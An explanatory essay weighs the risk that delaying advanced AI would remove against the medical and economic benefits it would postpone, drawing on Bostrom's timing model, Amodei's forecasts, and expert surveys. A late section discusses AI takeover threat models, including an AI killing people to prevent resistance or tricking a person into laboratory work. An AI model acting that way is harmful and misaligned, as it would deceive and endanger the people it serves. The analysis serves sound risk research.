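# Delaying advanced AI: the risk removed against the benefits lost

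## What is being weighed when advanced AI is delayed?

Delaying advanced AI means using laws, treaties or companies' voluntary restraint to make the most capable systems arrive later than they otherwise would. Supporters expect the extra time to make the arrival of these systems less dangerous. Opponents point out that a delay would also postpone the cures, longer lives and economic growth the systems might bring. Both may well be right, so the question is whether the danger a given delay removes outweighs the good it postpones.

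### The terms

The grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, adopted the term *transformative AI* to define the focus of its AI grants. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) described it roughly as future AI that sets off a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Muehlhauser wrote in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that most newcomers took this to mean something smaller, partly because "fourth industrial revolution" usually refers to a much more modest change. To show the intended scale, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. These measures changed far more after the industrial revolution than around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

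*Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. A system could transform medicine and industry without being superintelligent, since people might still outperform it in many fields.

In models for choosing the date of superintelligence, *launch* means the single moment when it goes into general use. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) admits there may be no such moment, because advances and deployments may instead accumulate. He keeps the simplification because it makes the trade-off easier to see, and he expects the reasoning to carry over to messier cases.

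*Catastrophe probability*, written p, is the chance that a launch kills everyone. Bostrom also allows a looser reading, in which p is the expected share of humanity that the launch kills. Under that reading, a launch with a 10% chance of killing everyone has the same p as one that is certain to kill a tenth of humanity. The two are equivalent for someone who only wants to know their own odds of survival, but not for someone who cares whether humanity continues, because in the second case nine tenths of people survive.

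*Existential risk* covers more than p. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012) defines it as a risk that could bring intelligent life from Earth to an early end, or could permanently and drastically ruin its chances of developing in a desirable way. A launch that killed nobody but left humanity permanently under a regime that no one could reform would add nothing to p, but it would still be an existential catastrophe.

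### The comparison

A delay lowers p only if people use the time, chiefly for alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend) and for testing and other precautions. Other dangers, such as war or engineered pandemics, can also arise during the delay, and Bostrom thinks a well-aligned superintelligence could help counter them. The relevant figure is therefore the reduction in p minus any risk the waiting adds.

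The reduction in risk is weighed against the benefits of a successful launch. With a one-year delay, most people alive today would receive those benefits a year late, but people who die during that year would never receive them. This is why mortality is so prominent in the arguments against delay.

A year's delay is worth it when the risk it removes, times the value a catastrophe would destroy, exceeds the value lost by waiting:

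Δp × V > C

Here Δp is the fall in catastrophe probability over the year, V is the value that a catastrophe would destroy, and C is the value lost by waiting a year. The inequality follows from comparing two expected values, which are averages over the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. If a catastrophe is worth nothing and a successful launch is worth V, then launching today has an expected value of (1 − p) × V, and launching a year from now has one of (1 − p + Δp) × V − C. Waiting is better exactly when Δp × V is larger than C.

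Dividing by V gives the *break-even risk reduction*, C / V, which is the smallest fall in the probability of catastrophe, in percentage points, that would justify a year of delay. Suppose a catastrophe would destroy 1,000 units of value and a year of delay would lose 5. The break-even risk reduction is then 0.5 percentage points. By this calculation, the delay is worthwhile if a year of safety work would cut p from 20% to 19%, but the launch should go ahead if the work would cut p only to 19.8%.

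In the inequality, C and V both rise with the benefits of advanced AI. C rises because a delay postpones more, and V rises because a catastrophe would destroy those benefits along with everything else. Larger benefits therefore do not settle the question in favour of speed.

C also depends on p, because delay loses only the benefits that a successful launch would have delivered. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, use this point in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, part of the book's online supplement. They respond to the objection that people will die during a delay whom superintelligence could have saved, and reply that superintelligence would kill those people too. If p is close to 100%, they are right, since a year's delay loses almost no benefits and gives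 everyone another year of ordinary life. If p is 5%, nearly all of the loss remains. Two people can therefore agree about everything that safety researchers might achieve in a year and still disagree about whether to wait, because their values of p differ.

V depends on which moral view one takes. On the *person-affecting view*, outcomes matter through their effects on particular people, which in this debate usually means people now alive. The loss from a catastrophe is then the rest of their lives, including any extra years a successful launch would have given them. On the *impersonal view*, the welfare of possible future people also counts, whether or not they would otherwise exist. If a catastrophe ends humanity, the loss therefore includes all the generations that might have followed, as well as the present one.

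These views put very different values on what a catastrophe destroys, so their break-even risk reductions differ too. In the invented example, if V is a thousand times larger and C is unchanged, a year's delay needs to remove only 0.0005 percentage points of risk to break even. But C may also grow once future people count, since they too might gain from an earlier start, so the break-even point depends on the ratio of C to V. A figure for acceptable risk means little unless its author states whose welfare it includes.

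### Roulette or surgery

Much of the public argument relies on two images. One comes from *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* (2023), an essay in the magazine Nautilus by Tam Hunt, a public policy lawyer and philosopher, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. It compares building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette with "a live round in almost every chamber".

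Hunt and Yampolskiy argue that nobody can control a superintelligence, even in principle. Control would require people to explain and predict the system's choices, and to verify both the explanations and the predictions. People already cannot explain the choices of present systems, and predicting exactly what a superintelligence would do would require comparable intelligence. Engineers could offer probable safety at best, which Hunt and Yampolskiy do not accept when the stakes are this high. They want companies to carry the burden of proof and development to pause now.

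A player who declines to pull the trigger in Russian roulette loses nothing. Hunt and Yampolskiy assume that the alternative to launching is also a safe wait, and they say outright that there is no hurry. In the inequality, this makes C zero, so any reduction in risk, however small, justifies a delay of any length.

Bostrom rejects the image for this reason. He compares humanity to a patient with advanced coronary artery disease who is considering a bypass operation. Without surgery, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small but slowly growing daily risk of a fatal cardiac event. Surgery carries a much higher risk of death on the day itself, but if it succeeds, the patient gains many years in better health. In this comparison, the illness is the ageing and disease that will kill everyone now alive within a few decades if advanced AI is not launched.

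The surgery comparison is a weaker argument for haste than it may appear. A patient can sensibly put off an operation when a more skilful surgeon may soon be available. Bostrom lists this among the things the decision depends on, along with the patient's tolerance for risk and how much better life would be after a cure, and he goes on to model how long the wait should be. The comparison still shows that waiting does harm, which the roulette comparison leaves out.

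The analogy also leaves things out. The illness kills individuals, and humanity has always survived their deaths by having children, but a failed operation on humanity would leave no survivors to do so. The analogy still fits Bostrom's question because he confines his analysis to people now alive. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he warns that a verdict on the best date, all things considered, would have to include other important factors. He is also a little more cautious there about his central claim that individual life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, calling it "plausible" rather than "clear", as he does in the working paper.

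A surgeon also asks the patient first. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, complains that Bostrom has not a word about consent.

The analogy also depends on the patient having no other treatment. Yudkowsky and Soares, responding to the general objection that people will die because of delay, argue that research on gene therapy, cancer vaccines and similar treatments can continue without superintelligence, and that narrowly focused AI can speed it up. If they are right, the untreated condition is milder than Bostrom suggests, and C is smaller. How much smaller depends on how fast medicine would advance without superintelligence, which can't be estimated from an analogy.

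### Never, later, or held back

The roulette argument is a case for never building superintelligence, though the essay in Nautilus presents it as a case for waiting. If control is impossible, time spent on safety work achieves very little. In *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, Hunt recounts a debate in which Yampolskiy guessed that such work might raise the chance of controllable AI from 1% to perhaps 2%, while Hunt guessed it would rise from one in a trillion to two in a trillion. On either guess, a year's pause helps almost entirely because nobody launches a superintelligence during it, and the same reasoning would justify extending the pause every year.

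Never building advanced AI, building it later and holding back a finished system are separate decisions, and a good argument about one may not hold for another.

Never building advanced AI gives up all its benefits, so the inequality for a single year does not apply. Instead, the total value of a successful launch, weighted by its probability, should be compared with the total value of a future without one. Bostrom replies to Yudkowsky and Soares that everyone also dies if nobody builds superintelligence. This is an argument against a permanent ban, at least for readers who care only about people now alive, but it shows only that an eighteen-month delay involves some loss. Yudkowsky and Soares may not want a permanent ban either. Bostrom notes that they propose a treaty of unlimited duration, yet seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

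Permanent renunciation may also count as an existential catastrophe. Bostrom's 2012 paper lists "permanent stagnation" as one of four classes of existential catastrophe, alongside human extinction. In this class, humanity survives but never comes close to the greatest productive power and control over nature that it could feasibly attain. One of his examples is a stable global regime that blocks further technological change. It is debatable whether a ban on superintelligence alone would have that effect, since other technology could continue to advance. But someone who takes the impersonal view cannot assume that never building superintelligence is the cautious choice.

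Building superintelligence later means slowing the work that leads to it, for instance by limiting the computing power used to train new systems. Safety researchers gain time, but they don't yet have the superintelligent system to study. They can study its weaker precursors and develop methods that seem likely to scale, but they have to hope that the design that finally succeeds resembles what they studied. Bostrom calls this period Phase 1 and doubts that anyone can change its length very much, because it depends largely on technical difficulty and on investment under intense competition.

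In what Bostrom calls Phase 2, developers have a finished system that they could launch but choose to hold back for a time. Researchers can now run the actual system in a confined setting, test how it behaves, and perhaps use its abilities to speed up their work. Bostrom expects safety to improve fastest at the start of this phase, then more slowly as the easier problems are solved. He also thinks that company leaders or policymakers may have a freer choice here than in Phase 1. However, others may already have capabilities just short of the finished system's, which could make the world more dangerous during the delay.

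A month of delay can therefore have a different Δp depending on when in the process it comes, even if it postpones much the same benefits. Someone may, without contradiction, oppose slowing research today but favour a year-long pause once a system is ready. They may also favour both, or neither because they doubt that any pause would end on time.

For years, mostly philosophers discussed these choices. In 2026 Häggström wrote that humanity had reached "crunch time", and reported that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, expected AI on the level of a "country of geniuses in a data center" perhaps as early as the end of that year, or a few years later. By the end of the year, heads of AI companies, including Amodei, were also calling for a slower pace, so people with some power over when advanced AI arrives were debating the timing in public.

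## What would a year of delay cost?

Opponents of delay usually measure its harm in lives lost. Bostrom writes that 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other tragedies, or 62 million a year. Population statistics support these figures. *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (Ritchie and Mathieu, 2023), which Our World in Data keeps up to date, puts deaths in 2025 at 63 million and the world's population at about 8.2 billion. IndexMundi's *World Deaths Clock*, based on the United Nations' 2024 projections, gives 172,975 deaths a day. About 0.77% of people, or one in 130, therefore die each year. The yearly total will probably rise for decades because the world's population is ageing.

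The Global Burden of Disease study, a worldwide count of what people die of, attributed almost two-thirds of deaths in 2023 to non-communicable diseases such as heart disease, stroke and diabetes, as Deseret News (2025) reported. That is about 42 million people a year at the current total. Such counts do not list ageing as a separate cause, but it raises the risk of most of these diseases, so their share of deaths is a rough guide to what treatments for ageing might prevent. The remaining third of deaths come from infections, complications around childbirth, malnutrition and injuries. Better medicine could prevent many of these too, though it would do little to prevent wars or road accidents.

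A year's delay would lead to fewer than the full 63 million deaths, and most of them would come after the year itself. Suppose that AI-made medicine would prevent 10 million deaths in the first year after the AI arrives, 20 million in the second and 30 million in every later year. If the AI arrives a year late, the medicine prevents no deaths in the first year, 10 million in the second, 20 million in the third and 30 million in every year from the fourth onwards. The delay therefore leads to 10 million extra deaths in each of the first three years, or 30 million in all. This is as many as the mature technology would prevent in a year, even though the technology would have prevented far fewer at the start.

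That result depends on the assumed number of deaths the mature technology would prevent, and on the assumption that delaying the AI by a year would delay the medicine by a full year.

### From discovery to delivery

Before a new treatment can save anyone, researchers must find a promising compound or technique, test it in cells and animals, and run trials in people. Regulators must then review the results. Manufacturers must produce the treatment in quantity, health systems must pay for it and get it to patients, and patients must be willing to take it. AI that can do research would speed up the early stages most.

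A year's delay in AI loses a full year of benefits only if no other step is holding those benefits up. For example, if laboratories already produce more drug candidates than hospitals can test, producing even more a year earlier will get few of them to patients any sooner.

Much of the debate about how fast the chain could move starts from a forecast by Amodei, the head of Anthropic. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he imagines "powerful AI", a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies. He predicts that it would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years.

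Amodei argues that biology lacks talent more than anything else. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of all progress in the field. Very few researchers make these discoveries, and the same people often make several. Many could have come much earlier. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. Amodei concludes that a vast supply of talented researchers could raise the rate of such discoveries at least tenfold.

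He expects this to bring reliable prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious diseases, at least 95% fewer cancer cases and deaths, prevention of Alzheimer's, and a doubling of the human lifespan to about 150 years. He admits that he has no rigorous method for making this list and that it will almost certainly be wrong in its details.

Amodei also lists what would hold such an AI back. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Good data are scarce, living systems are hard to predict, people and laws restrict what researchers may do, and the laws of physics cannot be broken. He is therefore very sceptical that anyone could get a century of progress in a single year.

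He is more hopeful about clinical trials than many of his critics. He thinks trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends survival by a few months, and researchers need huge studies to detect so small an effect. When a treatment works very well, approval comes faster, as with the mRNA COVID-19 vaccines, which took nine months. He therefore assumes that each drug would take about a year from start to finish, and allows for a few attempts at each problem.

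This reasoning is plausible for infections and for cancers that kill quickly, but much weaker for ageing. Researchers cannot show in a one-year trial that a drug adds decades of life unless they have a measurement that reliably predicts its effect on lifespan. Amodei recognises this difficulty and guesses that such measurements are the most important thing still missing. The largest estimates of lives saved all depend on slowing or reversing ageing, the part of his forecast with the least support.

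The benefits would also take time to reach people. Amodei thinks it would take 5 to 10 years for perhaps half of the health benefits to reach the poorest countries, and that even this would require a huge effort.

### How much of the year would medicine lose?

Ordinary research would continue during a delay, so a one-year delay would set progress back by slightly less than a year. If Amodei is right about the tenfold speed-up, a century of ordinary progress would take ten years once powerful AI exists. If the AI arrived a year late, ordinary research would complete one year's worth of that progress in the meantime, and the remaining 99 years' worth would take 9.9 years. The work would finish about eleven months late.

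Existing AI could shorten the delay further. If today's systems and specialised medical tools doubled the speed of ordinary research, the work would finish a little under ten months late. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that narrowly focused AI can keep helping medicine during a pause, but on this simple arithmetic it would have to make research five times as fast to cut the delay to six months, half the length of the pause.

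The arithmetic assumes the tenfold speed-up, and economists have examined that assumption closely. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Jones (2025) models research as a collection of tasks, some of which machines can perform. Progress depends on the share of tasks that AI can do, how well it does them, and how badly poor results on one task hold up the rest (the strength of the bottlenecks).

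Take the strictest case, in which extra output on one task cannot make up for a lack of output on another. Suppose AI also becomes infinitely good at every task it can do. Jones's formula then gives a simple limit on how much faster research can go for the same money:

maximum speed-up = 1 / (1 − share of tasks that AI does)

If AI does half the tasks, progress can become at most twice as fast, however capable the AI is, because people still have to do the other half at their old speed. A tenfold gain requires AI to do 90% of the tasks. With milder bottlenecks (a value of −1 for Jones's parameter θ), AI that did half the tasks could make progress up to four times as fast, and doing about 68% of them would be enough for a tenfold gain.

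Amodei could accept all of this. He expects AI to perform or direct nearly everything biologists do, including experiments run through laboratory robots or human assistants. He and the sceptics then disagree about how much of medicine consists of steps that no researcher can hurry. Jones's formula may even overestimate the speed-up here, since it measures progress per dollar, and extra money cannot shorten a five-year patient follow-up.

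Other critics focus on what happens after discovery. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* notes that standard economic models predict more growth from more researchers, but the world has already added a great many researchers without the expected result. It attributes this to the barriers new ideas face when people try to put them to use. In health, for example, researchers on the Global Burden of Disease study think lifestyle changes could prevent half of the deaths from non-communicable diseases, according to Deseret News. That would be about 20 million deaths a year from causes people already know how to avoid. New drugs can sometimes succeed where advice fails, as the recent obesity drugs have, but a lack of discoveries is clearly not the only obstacle.

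In *Could AI slow science?*, Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that AI could even hold research back. They want developers to build tools that address bottlenecks, such as finding errors, instead of tools that only produce more results.

### What had reached patients by 2026

By mid-2026, AI had changed researchers' work more visibly than patients' health. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is the best-known success, and its makers won a Nobel Prize. But Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote in June 2026 that AlphaFold had not yet revolutionised drug development. She also wrote that AI matches or beats radiologists at reading many types of medical image, and that her doctoral students now describe an analysis in plain English and let AI write the code.

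Doctors use AI too, both general chatbots and systems built for medicine. In *Generalist Versus Specialist*, Spichak (2026) describes a heated dispute over which kind gives better answers, but says the effect on real patients is the more critical question.

Both sides can use this record. It suggests that more capable AI might also take a long time to benefit patients, and that medicine could gain a good deal during a pause by making better use of what it already has. But AlphaFold helps with one early step in making a drug, so its modest effect so far is weak evidence about a system that could carry out most of the steps.

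The Argument, an online magazine, held a live debate in San Francisco that centred on a related difficulty. Language models do best on tasks where someone can quickly check the answer, but many tasks in the search for a cancer cure don't allow this. A computer can test a program in seconds, whereas it may take years to find out whether a drug prevents a tumour from returning.

### A patient who would rather wait

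Pierson's remarks come from *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*, an essay in The Atlantic. She carries a mutation that gives her a very high risk of breast, ovarian and other cancers. She was 35 and had just had her ovaries removed. One in four carriers of her mutation develops breast cancer by 40, and her mother, who also carries it, was diagnosed at 45. Amodei mentored Pierson when she was a student, and they both hoped to use AI to detect cancer. She would gain as much as almost anyone if his forecast came true, but she hopes that more advanced AI will come late.

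She gives two reasons. First, she doubts that AI will cure cancer soon. AI does best in games like chess, where it can generate endless data and experiment freely, but cancer data come from slow experiments on living things, and experimenting freely on patients would be unethical. She reports that most AI experts in a survey she advised also expect slower progress than the heads of AI companies do. Second, more powerful systems would affect much more than cancer, and she thinks institutions are unprepared. She writes that she would cheer for these systems if a cure for cancer were the only result.

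Her example is the release of Anthropic's model Fable 5 that month. The company feared that people might use it to develop biological weapons, so it blocked most basic questions about biology, and for a time the model was less useful for cancer research than its weaker predecessors. Within days the US government had barred foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic shut it down. The episode complicates the claim that speed saves lives, because a model that is too dangerous for biologists to use freely needs safety work before it can help them find cures.

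Emilia Javorsky, a physician, goes further than Pierson in the Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won’t Cure Cancer* (2026), arguing that AI companies are using a false promise to justify a dangerous race. Her interviewer, Tristan Harris, said they were answering advocates of speed, who note that cancer kills almost 10 million people a year and speak of an "invisible graveyard" of patients whom faster progress would have saved.

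Advocates of speed have a good reply to Pierson's first reason. Delay does harm even if a cure is distant. If AI would lead to a cure in 2045, and a year's delay pushes that to 2046, the people who die in between lose just as much as they would if the dates were 2030 and 2031. Pierson may well be no worse off, since she needs a cure soon, but other people would be. Her doubts about timing affect how much harm delay does only if the cure is distant because it needs trials and data, and delaying AI would not hold those up any further. Much of what she says about cancer research suggests this is the case, though she does not distinguish it from other reasons a cure might be distant.

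Amodei also anticipated the objection that AI cannot produce the missing data. He replied that the system he has in mind would design and run its own experiments, not just analyse other people's results. This reply is fair for laboratory work, but it does not help with experiments that would be wrong to perform on people.

Her second reason does not depend on any of this. Someone may believe that millions of people would die because of a delay and still want one if it removes a large enough danger. Pierson can accept that loss for herself, but other patients may not want to.

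### Growth, illness and poverty

A delay would also postpone economic growth. Suppose the world economy grows by 3% a year without transformative AI and by 10% with it, and that output today is 100. With AI from the start, output reaches 110 after one year and about 259 after ten. If the AI comes a year late, the figures are 103 and 243. The delayed economy stays about 6% smaller, because 1.03 / 1.10 is about 0.94, and it reaches each level of output about eight months later.

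The gap between the delayed economy and the undelayed one lasts only as long as the faster growth does. If AI raised growth for exactly twenty years after it arrived and growth then returned to 3%, the delayed economy would have the same twenty years of faster growth, a year later, and would catch up completely. The delay would lower income for a time but would not make the economy permanently smaller.

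Growth of 10% may also be slow to appear. Amodei assumes that developers could use the computers that trained an AI to run millions of copies of it. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* points out that the same computers have to serve customers, train the next model and run experiments. Its guess is that companies would use about 60% of their computing power for customers, 30% for training and 10% for experiments.

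Amodei describes a "dream scenario" in which poor countries grow 20% a year, though he does not expect it to happen by default. If those countries would otherwise grow 3% a year, delaying the boom by a year would leave their output about 14% lower for as long as it lasted. He is less confident about growth than about medicine. Corruption and weak institutions may hold growth back, and automation could make it harder for countries without much industry to develop at all.

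A columnist in the Czech newspaper Hospodářské noviny argues that the poorest would bear much of the cost of slowing AI down. The column describes a 2024 World Bank trial in Edo state, Nigeria, where secondary school pupils with an AI tutor learned in six weeks what takes others a year and a half to two years. The result supports wider use of AI in poor countries. It is weaker evidence against delaying more advanced systems, because schools could keep using the 2024 tutor during a pause in development.

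Dollar totals understate how much a loss matters to poor people. By Amodei's figures, yearly output per person is about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. A 6% loss would be $120 per person in sub-Saharan Africa and $4,500 in the United States. The American loss adds far more to the total, but $120 may decide whether a poor family can pay for food or medicine. The results of economists' models of growth under AI depend heavily on how much less extra income matters to people as they get richer.

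Death counts leave out nonfatal illness. Amodei estimates that hundreds of millions of people have a very low quality of life because of addiction, depression, schizophrenia and similar conditions, and he expects AI to help cure most of them. Health economists compare such harms with deaths using the *quality-adjusted life year*, a year of life weighted by its quality. If treatment would raise the quality of life of 300 million people from 0.5 to 0.8, on a scale where 1 is full health, they would lose 90 million quality-adjusted life years for each year they went without it. Nine million deaths would cause the same loss if each cut a life short by ten healthy years.

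These numbers are invented, and real ones would be hard to find. Nobody can say which patients an undiscovered treatment would have helped, and even today's statistics can easily miss people with severe mental illness and people in countries with poor health records.

### Three estimates

The number of lives lost to a year's delay depends on the 63 million deaths each year, the share of them that AI-made medicine would eventually prevent, and the fraction of a year by which the delay would set that medicine back. Only the first is well known, so the estimates below multiply it by assumed values for the other two. They leave out lost income and non-fatal illness.

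| Estimate | Deaths eventually prevented | How late the medicine comes | Lives lost per year of delay | Share of humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | about 5 weeks | 0.6 million | 0.008% |
| Middle | 50% | 6 months | 16 million | 0.19% |
| High | 90% | 12 months | 57 million | 0.70% |

The low estimate assumes that advanced AI adds modestly to what medicine would achieve without it, preventing fewer deaths than cancer causes today. It also assumes that existing AI supplies most of the new ideas, and that trials, approval and delivery determine when patients benefit. The figure could be even lower, because a year's delay in AI would cause no additional deaths if those later stages were the only limit on medical progress.

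In the middle estimate, treatments work against the major diseases but do little against ageing, so many patients who survive one disease soon die of another. The estimate also assumes that ordinary research and existing AI would make up for half of the progress lost in a year of delay.

The high estimate holds only if ageing can be cured, and only if nothing less advanced than the delayed AI can cure it. Bostrom assumes treatments that would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. In a population of today's size, about 6 million people would still die each year, mostly from accidents and other external causes, so the estimate is 57 million deaths rather than 63 million.

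There is no evidence for preferring the middle row's two assumptions to similar ones, so that row is not a best guess. The high row is more plausible if the delayed system is a superintelligence than if it is a somewhat better research assistant, because existing tools can do much of an assistant's work.

If only people now alive count, and their lives count equally, the last column also gives a rough break-even risk reduction in percentage points. On the high estimate, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than 0.7 points, and on the middle estimate by more than about 0.2. The break-even figures in the lower two rows are probably too high, because saving an 80-year-old from a heart attack may add only a few years of life, whereas a catastrophe would take all of everyone's remaining years. All three rows assume that the launch succeeds. With a 20%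 chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone, the expected loss from a year's delay on the high estimate falls from 57 million lives to about 46 million.

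## How much risk could a year of delay remove?

A year of delay removes some proportion of whatever risk exists at the start. Let p be the catastrophe probability of a launch today, and let g be the *rate of safety progress*, the proportion by which p falls during a year of waiting. The fall in percentage points is then

Δp = p × g

If p is 20% and a year of work removes a tenth of it, that year lowers p by 2 percentage points. A second year at the same rate starts from 18% and removes 1.8 points, so each further year removes a little less.

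| Catastrophe probability now | Points removed if g is 1% | If g is 10% | If g is 25% | Break-even on the high estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.66 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.63 |
| 20% | 0.2 | 2 | 5 | 0.56 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 5 | 12.5 | 0.35 |

The last column, which again counts only people now alive, multiplies the high estimate of the loss from a year's delay (0.70% of humanity) by the chance that the launch succeeds. If a year of work removes a tenth of the risk, waiting is worthwhile when the initial risk, p, is 10% but not when it is 5%. If it removes only a hundredth, waiting is worthwhile when p is 50% but not when it is 20%.

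### Estimates of the danger

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, the group wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 of them qualified for inclusion.

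Respondents estimated the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the same question in the 2023 survey.

Opinion changed less than the doubling of the median suggests. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%, and the mean rose by only about 2 points. In 2024, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, across three versions of the question. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart reported that the share in the previous round was already between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording.

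Respondents also disagreed widely around the median. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania notes that a quarter of the 2024 respondents gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything. If g is a tenth, a year's delay removes 0.1 points for someone at 1% and 2.5 points for someone at 25%. Using the high estimate of the benefits lost, the first person would let the launch go ahead and the second would wait.

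Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented in the sample, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts drew on. All the answers predate the events of 2026. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader argues that people underrate the survey's reliability because they misunderstand its method. That may be true of the sampling, but even a better sample would yield opinions about something that has never happened, and the researchers who ran the survey warn that expert judgement may be inaccurate here.

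Several people who work on the most advanced systems have given figures of their own, most of them at or above the survey's median:

- Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).
- Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about half and compared it to a coin toss. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje*, an article on a Czech technology site, took this from interviews published by the nonprofit Palisade Research.
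- Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10% in the same series, and called that absurdly high.
- Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing all humans, potentially within a decade, did not seem unreasonable, as NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reported.

Hubinger's figure and the survey's median are both about 10%, but his is the stronger claim because it covers only extinction within ten years. The survey question also covered permanent disempowerment and set no time limit.

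These individuals aren't a random sample. Palisade approached people through its own contacts and acknowledges that safety staff are overrepresented among them. The audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard is an extreme case of the same problem. Before the event, their mean estimate was 50.5% on a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes much of the gap to who chose to attend.

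A larger panel also estimated a 10% chance, but of a far milder event. NDTV reports that more than 270 experts saw a 10% chance that AI would cause over a million deaths, or over $100 billion in losses, within five years unless more safeguards were introduced. The panel appears to be the one in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), where nearly all of the 272 experts had worked on AI risk for at least two years and only nine came from leading AI companies. This 10% can't serve as a value for p, because a cyberattack that shut down banks for a few weeks might meet the financial threshold without killing anyone.

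### Takeover, extinction and deaths

Even the estimates of extinction need adjusting before they can be used in the inequality. In the timing models, p is the probability of catastrophe if superintelligence is launched on a given date. The AI Impacts respondents were estimating the probability of extinction eventually, including in futures where nobody builds superintelligence. Suppose a respondent answers 10%, thinks there is an 80% chance that superintelligence will be built, and sees no danger from lesser systems. Their probability of catastrophe given a launch is then 12.5%. If they also expect safety methods to improve or governments to step in before the launch, they should give an even higher probability for a launch today.

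In a risk estimate, the event being estimated matters as much as the date. A *takeover* means that AI systems gain control of the world and people cannot win it back. Extinction means that nobody survives. The chance of takeover, the chance of extinction and the expected share of people killed can differ a great deal. For example, suppose the chance of a takeover is 20%, and that half of takeovers would kill everyone, a quarter would kill half of humanity and a quarter would kill nobody. The chance of extinction from takeover is then 10%, and the expected share killed is 12.5%.

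People might survive an AI takeover. They may pose little threat to a system that already controls the world, and keeping them alive would take a tiny part of its resources, so even a slight concern for human welfare might be enough. But the system might kill people to stop them from resisting or building a rival, or its industry might make the planet uninhabitable as a side effect. Nate Soares thinks extinction is the most likely outcome. He told Scripps News, in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, that he means "literally everyone on the planet dying".

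Critics reply that killing everyone would be very hard. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University who also holds a doctorate in microbiology, told Scripps News that after a lethal virus is designed, someone would still have to carry out a long series of delicate steps in the right order and under the right conditions, and that a single mistake could ruin the result. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project answered that a clever enough system could trick a person into doing the laboratory work.

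Xing's objection is strongest against a sudden attack by a system that controls nothing yet, and weaker after a takeover, when the system would have laboratories, factories and as much time as it needed. So his argument might reasonably lower someone's estimate of the chance of extinction in the first month after a launch without changing their estimate of the chance of a takeover.

Some warnings concern only takeover and don't estimate how many people would die. For example, Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

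Even if only people now alive count, a takeover that kills no one could deprive them of most of the years they would otherwise have lived. If a person has 40 ordinary years left and would live 1,400 years after a successful launch, as Bostrom assumes, a takeover that left them unharmed but without the life-extending medicine would take away about 97% of those 1,400 years. The more years someone expects to gain from superintelligence, the closer such a takeover comes to death in the calculation, unless the system in control shares its medicine. If it doesn't, using only the chance of extinction for p would understate what a delay protects.

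### What might a year achieve?

Estimates of the second number, g, are much rarer and come from informal argument. Some advocates of a slowdown guess that five well-timed years would at least halve the risk, which means a fall of about 13% a year or more. Some opponents expect a tiny effect and find even a cut of ten percentage points from a five-year delay implausible.

These claims are harder to compare than they look, because one concerns a proportion and the other a number of points. The fall in p needed to gain ten points in five years depends on the starting risk:

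- From 50%, p has to fall to 40%, which takes a g of a little over 4% a year.
- From 20%, p has to halve, which takes about 13% a year.
- From 10%, the work has to eliminate the risk entirely.

Someone who puts the risk of launching now at 5% can't accept that a delay would remove ten percentage points of risk, however much they value safety research. So people disagree about what a delay would achieve partly because they disagree about how dangerous a launch is now.

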